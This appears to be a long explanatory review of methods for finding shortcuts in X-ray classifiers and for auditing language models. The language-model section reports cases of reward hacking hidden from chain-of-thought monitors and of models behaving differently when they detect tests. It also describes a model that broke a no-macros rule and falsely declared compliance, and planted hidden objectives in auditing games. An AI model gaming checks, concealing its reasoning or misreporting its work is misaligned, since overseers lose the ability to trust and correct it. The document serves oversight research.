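Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. The teams had often taken positive and negative images from different sources, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way, using 408 positive images from publications and websites and negative images from a single American hospital. On images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

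This external test showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. Saliency maps suggested one. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the laterality markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side. The markers differed in style between the two sources.

DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between positive and negative images. Adding a marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and adding one typical of negative images lowered them. Both effects were significantly larger than the effect of swapping random patches of the same size. The team also ruled out some other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler networks showed the same drop, and so did networks tested only on positive cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

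A good result at another hospital would not have shown that the networks relied on the right evidence, because some shortcuts work in more than one place. The positive and negative patients were positioned differently in the Spanish data too, so a network that used positioning would have kept some of its accuracy there. Editing the image can reveal this kind of shortcut, and *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) makes the same point about test sets that share the training data's bias. However, the investigator has to know which variable to change.

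Someone who suspects a particular shortcut may be able to test for it without an explanation. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays of the condition also show its treatment. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. When Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, the AUCs were much closer, at 0.840 and 0.812. But a program had labelled the drains in the healthy patients' images, and when the researchers inspected five images, they found unlabelled drains in three. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that MedCLIP doesn't rely on the shortcut.

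### Models with planted signals

In both the husky experiment and the COVID-19 study, the spurious signal was visible in the images people examined. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2022 that explanations could help confirm a visible signal that someone already suspected, but did not reliably reveal an unknown one.

They used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising dog breeds. In each, they added a signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To verify that a model $f$ had learned to depend on signal $c$, they calculated a spurious score:

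$$\text{SC}_{c,j}(f) = \Pr_{x \,:\, f(x) \neq j}\bigl[f(x \oplus c) = j\bigr].$$

Here $j$ is the class that had the signal in training, and $x \oplus c$ is image $x$ with the signal added. If a model assigns 100 hand X-rays to other classes, but assigns 90 of them to "pre-puberty" once the tag is added, its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

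They then compared saliency maps using a measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They made three main comparisons:

- **Known signal:** the spurious model's map for an image with the signal, against an ideal map that marks only the signal. High similarity is good.
- **Unknown signal:** the spurious model's map against the normal model's, for an image without the signal. High similarity is bad, because nothing would alert an engineer who has only such images.
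- **False alarm:** the two models' maps for an image with the signal. High similarity is bad, because the normal model appears to use the signal too.

The results for the hand X-rays were as follows.

| Comparison | Signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
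| Unknown signal | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well when it was present, and none highlighted the blur. But the normal model's maps often highlighted the tag too. Their similarity to the ideal map for a tag-dependent model was between 0.46 and 0.61. To find out whether a model uses a highlighted tag, an engineer therefore has to add or remove the tag and run the model again.

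The evidence on unknown signals is harder to interpret. For three of the methods, the similarity was below 0.4, which is weak on the paper's own scale, so the two models' maps differed. That difference probably wouldn't help an engineer, who has no normal version of the model to compare with. It also doesn't identify a tag that is absent from the image.

The other kinds of explanation had similar limits. TCAV, the concept method, detected the tag and the stripes when the investigators tested for those concepts, but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary anatomical concepts, the spurious and normal models looked alike. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps. Ranking training examples by influence could also expose a signal, but only if the investigator chose a test image that contained it. Adebayo and colleagues also considered finding concepts automatically by dividing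 images into segments, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### What 200 participants recommended

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, but 52 were unfamiliar with the field. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

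| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV gave the spurious model a median rating below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning.

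The table supports a slightly milder conclusion. Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3. The paper marks these results as statistically significant, but a median of 3 would not stop a hospital from installing a faulty model. SmoothGrad and TCAV left the normal model's median at 4, so they did make people warier of the spurious model in particular. Influential examples lowered both models' ratings equally, which suggests they made people more cautious in general.

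### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations can contain the evidence even if people don't notice it. They also objected that Adebayo and colleagues' similarity measures are hard to interpret. In an artificial example, saliency maps made of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, compared with 1.000 for perfect maps.

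Their alternative replaces the human investigator with a program. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that depended on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier to identify a model's group from its explanations, using 70 models from each group for training and the remaining 30 for testing. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

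| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 to 0.83 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Influential training examples | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.72 |

The ranges cover three signals: a small square, a stripe and noise across the whole image. For the three-dimensional shapes, integrated gradients maps almost always revealed that the model relied on the signal, even when the images lacked it and came from classes it had never appeared with. But Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these maps that a person might use to detect this reliance.

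This revises the earlier finding without overturning it. The classifier learned from models that depended on the signal it was meant to detect, so someone had to know the signal to train it. An engineer who has only one model and doesn't already suspect a particular signal can't do this. The images were also far simpler than X-rays.

### Plausible maps for wrong diagnoses

A hospital might hope to use saliency maps in another way, by distrusting any diagnosis whose map highlights the wrong place. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with two networks trained at one American hospital. They evaluated the networks there, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi, which made 303,768 decisions per network. For each map they calculated

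$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution that falls in the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the chest region covers}},$$

so a map spread evenly over the image has $E = 1$. If plausible maps accompany correct diagnoses, $E$ should be higher when the network correctly reports a finding than when it reports one that isn't there.

The table gives AUCs for how well $E$ and the network's own confidence separated correct from wrong findings. They are for one of the two networks and use Grad-CAM, a common kind of saliency map.

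| | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map concentrated on the chest ($E$) | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Network's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The map was useless at two of the sites and worse than confidence at the third. Chapagai and colleagues also built an error detector from confidence scores at the training hospital and tried adding $E$ to it. For both networks, the results rule out a gain in AUC of more than 0.011 at any site. In Hanoi, adding $E$ made the detector for this network worse. Concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but with fewer in Hanoi. LIME and SHAP showed a similar change between the hospitals.

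The maps depended on what the networks had learned, since they changed completely when the researchers randomised the final layers. But a network usually reports a false finding because something in the chest resembles the disease, so the map highlights the chest in those cases too. $E$ is a crude measure that would not detect a network relying on the wrong part of a lung, and the study did not test how radiologists would interpret the maps. Still, the study is good evidence that a map highlighting the right place shouldn't make anyone more confident in an individual diagnosis.

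### Editing images to test for shortcuts

Recent image generators make the confirming step much easier, because they can change one thing in an X-ray and leave the rest almost intact. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) adds a disease to an existing X-ray from a written description. Two radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic. For the six conditions used in the main tests, the radiologists found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of the images.

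Cooke and colleagues added one disease at a time to X-rays that showed none, and ran several published models on them. The models' predictions often rose for diseases that nobody had added. Even in the model least affected overall, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points.

They then trained a model on both real and edited images. Its AUC for fluid in the lungs was 0.901 at the training hospital, compared with 0.766 for a model trained only on real images from the same hospital. On images from Stanford, its AUC was 0.762, compared with 0.702 for the other model. The gain at a second hospital supports the claim that the original model had used shortcuts, although it doesn't show that they were the only cause.

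The edits sometimes changed more than intended. For most of the other conditions the tool added, the radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the edited images, so a model that predicted an enlarged heart may have been correct. The retrained model also tended to miss one disease when another was present, probably because the tool had added only one disease to each edited image.

### Searching for signals nobody has named

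An edit can only test a signal that someone has thought of, and saliency maps are poor at revealing signals that aren't in a specific part of the image. *Mask of Truth* reports that SHAP revealed a model using pacemakers as evidence of an enlarged heart, but warns that SHAP might miss noise that a particular scanner leaves across the whole image.

Such signals exist in real data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check whether one property, such as sharpness, can distinguish the positive from the negative images in a dataset. The networks found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. The sharpness shortcut is a real-world counterpart to Adebayo and colleagues' blur. The method examines the data instead of a model's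 explanations, but it still needs a list of properties to check.

Newer methods try to generate the list automatically. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to read a text classifier's training examples without their labels and propose superficial patterns that shouldn't matter to the task. Each pattern comes with a short test that a computer can run on any text, and a second language model edits texts so that the investigator can check whether the classifier depends on the pattern. *UNBOX* (2026) does something similar for image classifiers, using only black-box access. It refines a written description until it matches whatever most strongly triggers a class. One classifier's "space bar" class responded most strongly to scenes of people typing, whether or not the key was visible.

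Examples like this show that a method can find surprising shortcuts, but not how many it misses. To measure that, researchers would have to plant signals, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and then count how many of them investigators find without being told what they are. Others have begun to do this with language models.

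## Checking the behaviour of language models

Researchers can plant a behaviour in a language model much as they planted tags in X-rays, but it is harder to tell whether an investigator has found it. A classifier has a fixed set of outputs, so the bank's model checker could count the decisions that changed with the form version. Suppose the bank also uses a language model to answer customers' questions, and the checker suspects the model of steering them towards the bank's own products. Two answers can differ in every word and still give the same advice, so someone has to judge what counts as a change. The steering might appear only after several messages, or only when a customer mentions a rival bank.

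A checker can ask a language model what it is doing, which isn't possible with a scoring model. Any other explanation method has to be more useful than asking.

### The model's own account

When someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, the reply is another output. Nothing ensures that it accurately describes the computation behind the first answer, even if it is plausible. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so this reasoning isn't strictly a post-hoc explanation. The model can use it to work out the answer, which makes it better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, but it can still omit factors that influenced the answer.

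*CoT Monitoring* describes a 2025 test in which OpenAI researchers used a second language model to watch for reward hacking during a training run. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The monitor caught far more of the hacking in coding tasks when it could read the model's written reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

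This evidence becomes less reliable if training penalises what the reasoning contains. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), this was a small training run that was not part of any production model. Results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) show that hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably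 caused the change.

A monitor that counted those terms would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. Nearly two thirds of the hacks still appeared in the written reasoning at the end of the run. Written reasoning can therefore reveal a problem, but finding nothing in it is weak evidence that there is no problem. Google's stated policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

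### Gradients and relevance patching

The other sources of explanation use the model's internal values. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called an embedding, then transforms these lists layer by layer. The lists inside the network are called activations. Finally, it gives every possible next token a score called a logit.

Gradient attribution is simplest when the answer comes down to two tokens, such as "yes" and "no". Let $\Delta$ be the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". The investigator computes how quickly $\Delta$ changes with each token's embedding $e_t$ and adds up the sizes for each part of the prompt:

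$$\text{score}(\text{part}) = \sum_{t \in \text{part}} \left\| \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial e_t} \right\| .$$

If the bank's model reads an applicant's letter, the sentence about debt gets one score and the applicant's name gets another.

Patching measures the effect of a swap. The investigator runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as "high debt" and "low debt", copies one activation from the second run into the first, and records how far $\Delta$ moves. Doing this for every activation takes too many runs, so a common shortcut estimates the effect from a gradient:

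$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ is the original activation and $a'$ is its replacement. This is a straight-line estimate, and it fails where the slope changes between $a$ and $a'$. Relevance patching, or RelP, replaces the gradient with coefficients from a set of rules for passing the output score back through the layers. The rules aim to reduce the noise that ordinary gradients pick up in a deep network.

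Both methods explain a number. To use them on the suspected steering, the checker would first have to express it as one, such as the logit for the bank's name minus the logit for a rival's. Only someone who already suspects the behaviour can choose this contrast.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders don't need a suspicion to start from. They describe each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned list. An encoder calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those numbers:

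$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $f$ holds the features' activities, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction. Training chooses the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise the loss $\mathcal{L}$ over many activations. The first part of the loss penalises differences between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, and the second penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero.

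Suppose an activation has only two numbers, $x = (1.2, 1.6)$, and three features have directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder uses these directions as its weights, with offsets of −1.6, −1.6 and −0.05, and the decoder has no offset.

- The first feature gets 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, which becomes 0.
- The second gets 1.6 − 1.6 = 0.
- The third gets 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 − 0.05 = 1.95.

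The decoder returns 1.95 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.17, 1.56), so the squared error is 0.0025. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.195, and the total loss is 0.1975.

The first two features could also have rebuilt the activation perfectly, with activities of 1.2 and 1.6, but the penalty would have been 0.28. The loss is therefore lower with the third feature, which gives a shorter description. The network may still be using the two numbers separately.

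Training an autoencoder doesn't name its features, so a person or another language model reads the texts on which each feature is most active and writes a label, such as "student debt". *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists instability as a known problem, since autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn different features.

### Circuit tracing

A list of active features doesn't show how the model got from the prompt to the answer. Circuit tracing estimates the connections. It replaces parts of the network with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict what a part of the network will output from what goes in. For one prompt, it holds fixed the components that move information between tokens. The contribution of feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is then a simple product,

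$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. If the student-debt feature has an activity of 1.95 and a connection of 0.4 to a "high risk" feature, it contributes 0.78. The largest contributions form a graph that leads from the prompt to the answer.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model processed the question, and they outweighed a feature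 for the tool's 92. The model had apparently calculated the answer before calling the tool and then used its own result.

The graph covers one prompt and describes the replacement parts, which reproduce the original network imperfectly. Before relying on it, an investigator has to change the features in the original model and check that the answer changes as predicted.

### Turning activations into text

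Features and graphs take expertise to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language introduction, presents a method that produces ordinary sentences instead. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the one under study. The first turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$. The second, the reconstructor $R$, has to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average error $\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$, and the researchers compare this with the error $\mathcal{L}_0$ that they would get by always guessing the average activation:

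$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}}{\mathcal{L}_0} .$$

If $\mathcal{L}_0$ were 1 and $\mathcal{L}$ were 0.3, the text would account for 70% of the variation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders reached 60% to 80%.

The introduction's subtitle, "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", overstates the result, because an explanation can help to rebuild an activation and still be partly false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation included a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more often true. But they could measure this only for claims about the input, because nobody can check claims about the model's internal processing against the passage.

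The readable style is not evidence of faithfulness either. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text, and taught both parts using its summaries before the main training. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

Editing an explanation gives stronger evidence. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was given a couplet to finish and normally ended it with "rabbit". The explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, turned both versions of the explanation into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The procedure worked only about half the time, and some completions were garbled. The test shows that the explanation captured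 something the model used, but not that every sentence in it was accurate.

An activation oracle also turns activations into text, but it answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to do this on about a million examples. The examples included questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes/no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after an activation. To ask a question, the investigator inserts the activation $v$ at a placeholder in the oracle's prompt:

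$$h' = h + \|h\| \, \frac{v}{\|v\|} .$$

Here $h$ is the oracle's own activation at that point, and the scaling gives the inserted activation the same size.

One test used models that gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal values. On models that followed coded instructions without revealing them, the figures were 59% and 52%. A third kind of secret was also tested, and the oracle equalled or beat the best black-box method on two of the three.

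A correct answer doesn't prove that the oracle read the model's internal state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. The secret words avoid this problem because they appeared nowhere in the text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewording of the questions changed the scores by up to 10 points. A question such as "Does the model favour the bank's products?" also gives the oracle a clue to guess from, whereas an autoencoder produces its text without being asked a question.

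### Auditing games

Researchers test whether any of these methods help an investigator by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing who finds it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Marks and colleagues (2025), is an influential example. Its model had learned to exploit the flaws of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the training data included documents about an invented academic paper listing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on most of these biases without revealing why. An investigator had to work out that the odd habits had a common cause.

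Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. Four teams are too few to compare tools, and nobody can repeat the exercise after learning the answer. AuditBench therefore uses a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator to examine 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, agreeing with their mistakes or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models rarely describe their planted behaviour when asked. The investigator can always chat with the model, and in most conditions it has one extra tool. It then makes ten guesses, and a run succeeds if any of them is right.

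| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the investigator has begun, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

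The three best tools need only black-box access. In each, another language model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques succeeded in only 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, no better than ordinary chat, so the gain came from trying many varied inputs.

White-box tools helped on some models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours using either documents that described them or conversations that demonstrated them. On the easier half of the document-trained models, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest group of conversation-trained models, no tool of any kind raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary chat.

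Tools that revealed useful evidence on their own often failed to help the investigator, so Sheshadri and colleagues read the transcripts to see why. The investigator never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without generated prompts. Making models answer more honestly led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. One model's planted behaviour was to write code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and coding.

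The sparse autoencoder tool worked well when its feature labels suggested an obvious question. One model criticised AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs using ordinary chat, and in eight using sparse autoencoder features about AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools, so internal access helped here but wasn't necessary.

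These results depend on both the tool and the investigator using it. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as investigators improve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a stronger investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the hidden-objective model. With a natural-language autoencoder, it could identify the root cause without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved. Sparse autoencoders didn't help. When the investigator could search the original training documents, it did well, and adding the natural-language autoencoder didn't improve its results.

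Scores also depend on how researchers made the models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examines models with planted biases in clinical tasks and reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model stated its bias and how often a black-box audit succeeded. A benchmark full of models that often state their biases will therefore make asking questions look effective. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which applies the same kind of test to explanation tools, says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to naturally occurring ones.

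### Comparing a tool with simply asking

An investigator with an internal tool may succeed because the model would have revealed the behaviour anyway. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder. To rule it out, a test has to compare the tool with asking the model, using the same examples. They make the argument precise with a bound on what a tool can add:

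$$0 \leq \text{Acc}^*(D, V, W) - \text{Acc}^*(D, V) \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)} .$$

$\text{Acc}^*$ is the best possible accuracy at predicting the model's answer $Y$ to a new input $X$. The predictor has example questions and answers $D$, the model's own account $V$ and, on the left-hand side only, the tool's output $W$. The term $I$ measures how much information $W$ adds about $Y$ beyond $X$, $D$ and $V$. If $I$ is 0.005 nats, the tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. If the model's account gives the full rule, $I$ is zero and the tool can't raise it at all. A real investigator might still do better with the tool, because it draws attention to something already in the examples.

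Pando consists of 720 small language models, each trained to make a yes/no decision, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts. The hidden rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these facts. Zhong and colleagues trained a third of the models to give no account of their decisions, a third to give the true rule, and a third to give a false rule based on irrelevant facts. They then gave a language model ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had it write down the rule it inferred. A second language model used that rule to predict 90 other decisions. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly.

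| Information besides the ten decisions | No account | True account | False account |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own account | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but assuming a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

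The margins of error are about two points either way. Asking the model was best when its account was true and worst when it was false. Zhong and colleagues estimated that gradient-based methods helped by 3 to 5 points when the account was absent or misleading, and found no reliable benefit from the other internal tools. In practice, an investigator doesn't know which column applies. This favours relevance patching, which was within 2.4 points of the best result in every column.

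The last row is a reason not to read too much into that advantage. It comes from a program that found decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and took a majority vote, without access to the model's internals. When the account was false, the program came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. Knowing what kind of rule to expect helped almost as much as looking inside the model, much as Günther and colleagues' theorems would suggest, but an auditor of a real language model lacks that knowledge.

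Gradient methods identified the facts that mattered better than the accuracies suggest. Zhong and colleagues scored the facts named in each inferred rule with F1, which is 100% only if the rule names all the right facts and no others. When the models gave no account, relevance patching scored 78.4%, compared with 61.6% for the decisions alone. Much of this advantage disappeared from the predictions because the investigator also had to find the exact thresholds, such as a risk above 70.

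To see why the tools differed, Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores each tool gave the facts. For relevance patching, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for an extra 56% of the variation. For the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations directly into predicted words, the identity of the fact accounted for 47% of the variation, and membership of the rule added only 2%. The sparse autoencoder's scores also carried almost no extra information about the rule. These last two tools mostly reflected what the prompt was about rather than what decided the answer.

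However, the task suits gradients because the output is yes or no and the prompt names every relevant fact. Pando also used models with only 2 billion parameters, and its main comparison didn't include activation oracles or natural-language autoencoders. Its results are good evidence about how to find the inputs behind a simple decision, but weaker evidence about how to find an unsuspected habit in long conversations.

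### Internal evidence in release assessments

By 2026 Anthropic was using some of these tools to audit models before release. The most convincing example is a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the natural-language autoencoder's explanations referred to Russian long before the model wrote any. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They then found such examples in the training data, and these, rather than the autoencoder's explanations, are the evidence for the finding.

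Explanations can also help check the safety tests themselves. A test predicts little about ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are being tested, but a model could represent the situation as a test without writing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore examined explanations for 50 random tokens from each test conversation and counted the conversations in which at least one explanation referred to an evaluation.

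On 10 of 16 tests, the researchers counted more than 5% of the conversations as ones the model appeared to treat as a test. On seven of those ten, the model's written output never mentioned a test. They counted only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations. Nobody can observe directly whether a model treats a conversation as a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed as expected. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all eleven tests they tried. Shifting the model's activations towards or away from a representation of being tested also moved it in the expected direction.

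This measure supports comparisons between tests, but not absolute rates, because counting a conversation based on one token in 50 is an arbitrary rule. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, because the random tokens often missed the relevant passage. A low figure therefore doesn't establish that the model treated the test as real.

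In the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the tool suggested a possible motive for misconduct that was already visible. The instructions for a programming task prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. The model used one anyway and added a line declaring that it had not. The code alone proves that the declaration was false. The autoencoder's explanations described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, which the written output never mentioned. Only the claim about motive depends on internal evidence, and it is less certain than the rest.

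None of these uses is evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. The method also takes too much computation for a complete search, because it writes about 500 tokens to explain a single activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token in a conversation of more than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor first has to decide which conversations to examine, and which parts of them.

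## Finding edge cases

Suppose seasonal workers make up 0.5% of the bank's applicants, and the model gets 40% of their cases wrong. These mistakes add only 0.5% × 40% = 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate. A reviewer who reads 100 random applications has about a 61% chance ($0.995^{100}$) of seeing no seasonal workers and an 82% chance of seeing none of these mistakes. A single mistake wouldn't look like a pattern. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one seasonal worker, the reviewer would need to read about 600 applications.

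Measuring accuracy separately for each group would expose the problem, but only if someone has thought of the group and has enough cases from it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built image datasets with a spurious signal that pointed to the wrong class in two small groups. Each group made up 1% of the data, which left two images per group among the 200 used to choose between models. A model that used only the spurious signal would get 98% of the 200 right and all four of the rare images wrong. They found that having so few rare images made the choice between models unreliable.

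A method such as SHAP or LIME explains the output for an input that someone already has, so finding edge cases requires some other procedure to supply the inputs. Researchers have tried clustering the explanations for a whole dataset, grouping a model's errors, and having an AI agent edit inputs to see what changes.

### Clustering the explanations for a whole dataset

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) presents spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts saliency maps automatically because nobody can look carefully through thousands of them. SpRAy starts by computing a map for every image in a class using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model in proportion to each part's contribution. For example, if a unit with a score of 0.6 received contributions of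 2 and 1 from two earlier units, those units get 0.4 and 0.2.

SpRAy then shrinks the maps to the same small size and links each one to the maps most similar to it. Let $w_{ij}$ be the strength of the link between maps $i$ and $j$, let $W$ be the table of all these strengths, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with each map's total. In its simplest form, the analysis computes the eigenvalues of

$$L = D - W .$$

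The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. Four maps linked in two pairs, with each link of strength 1, give eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2. If a link of strength 0.1 joins one map from each pair, the eigenvalues become roughly 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The large gap after the second value still indicates two groups. A person then looks at a few images from each group to work out what the model is doing.

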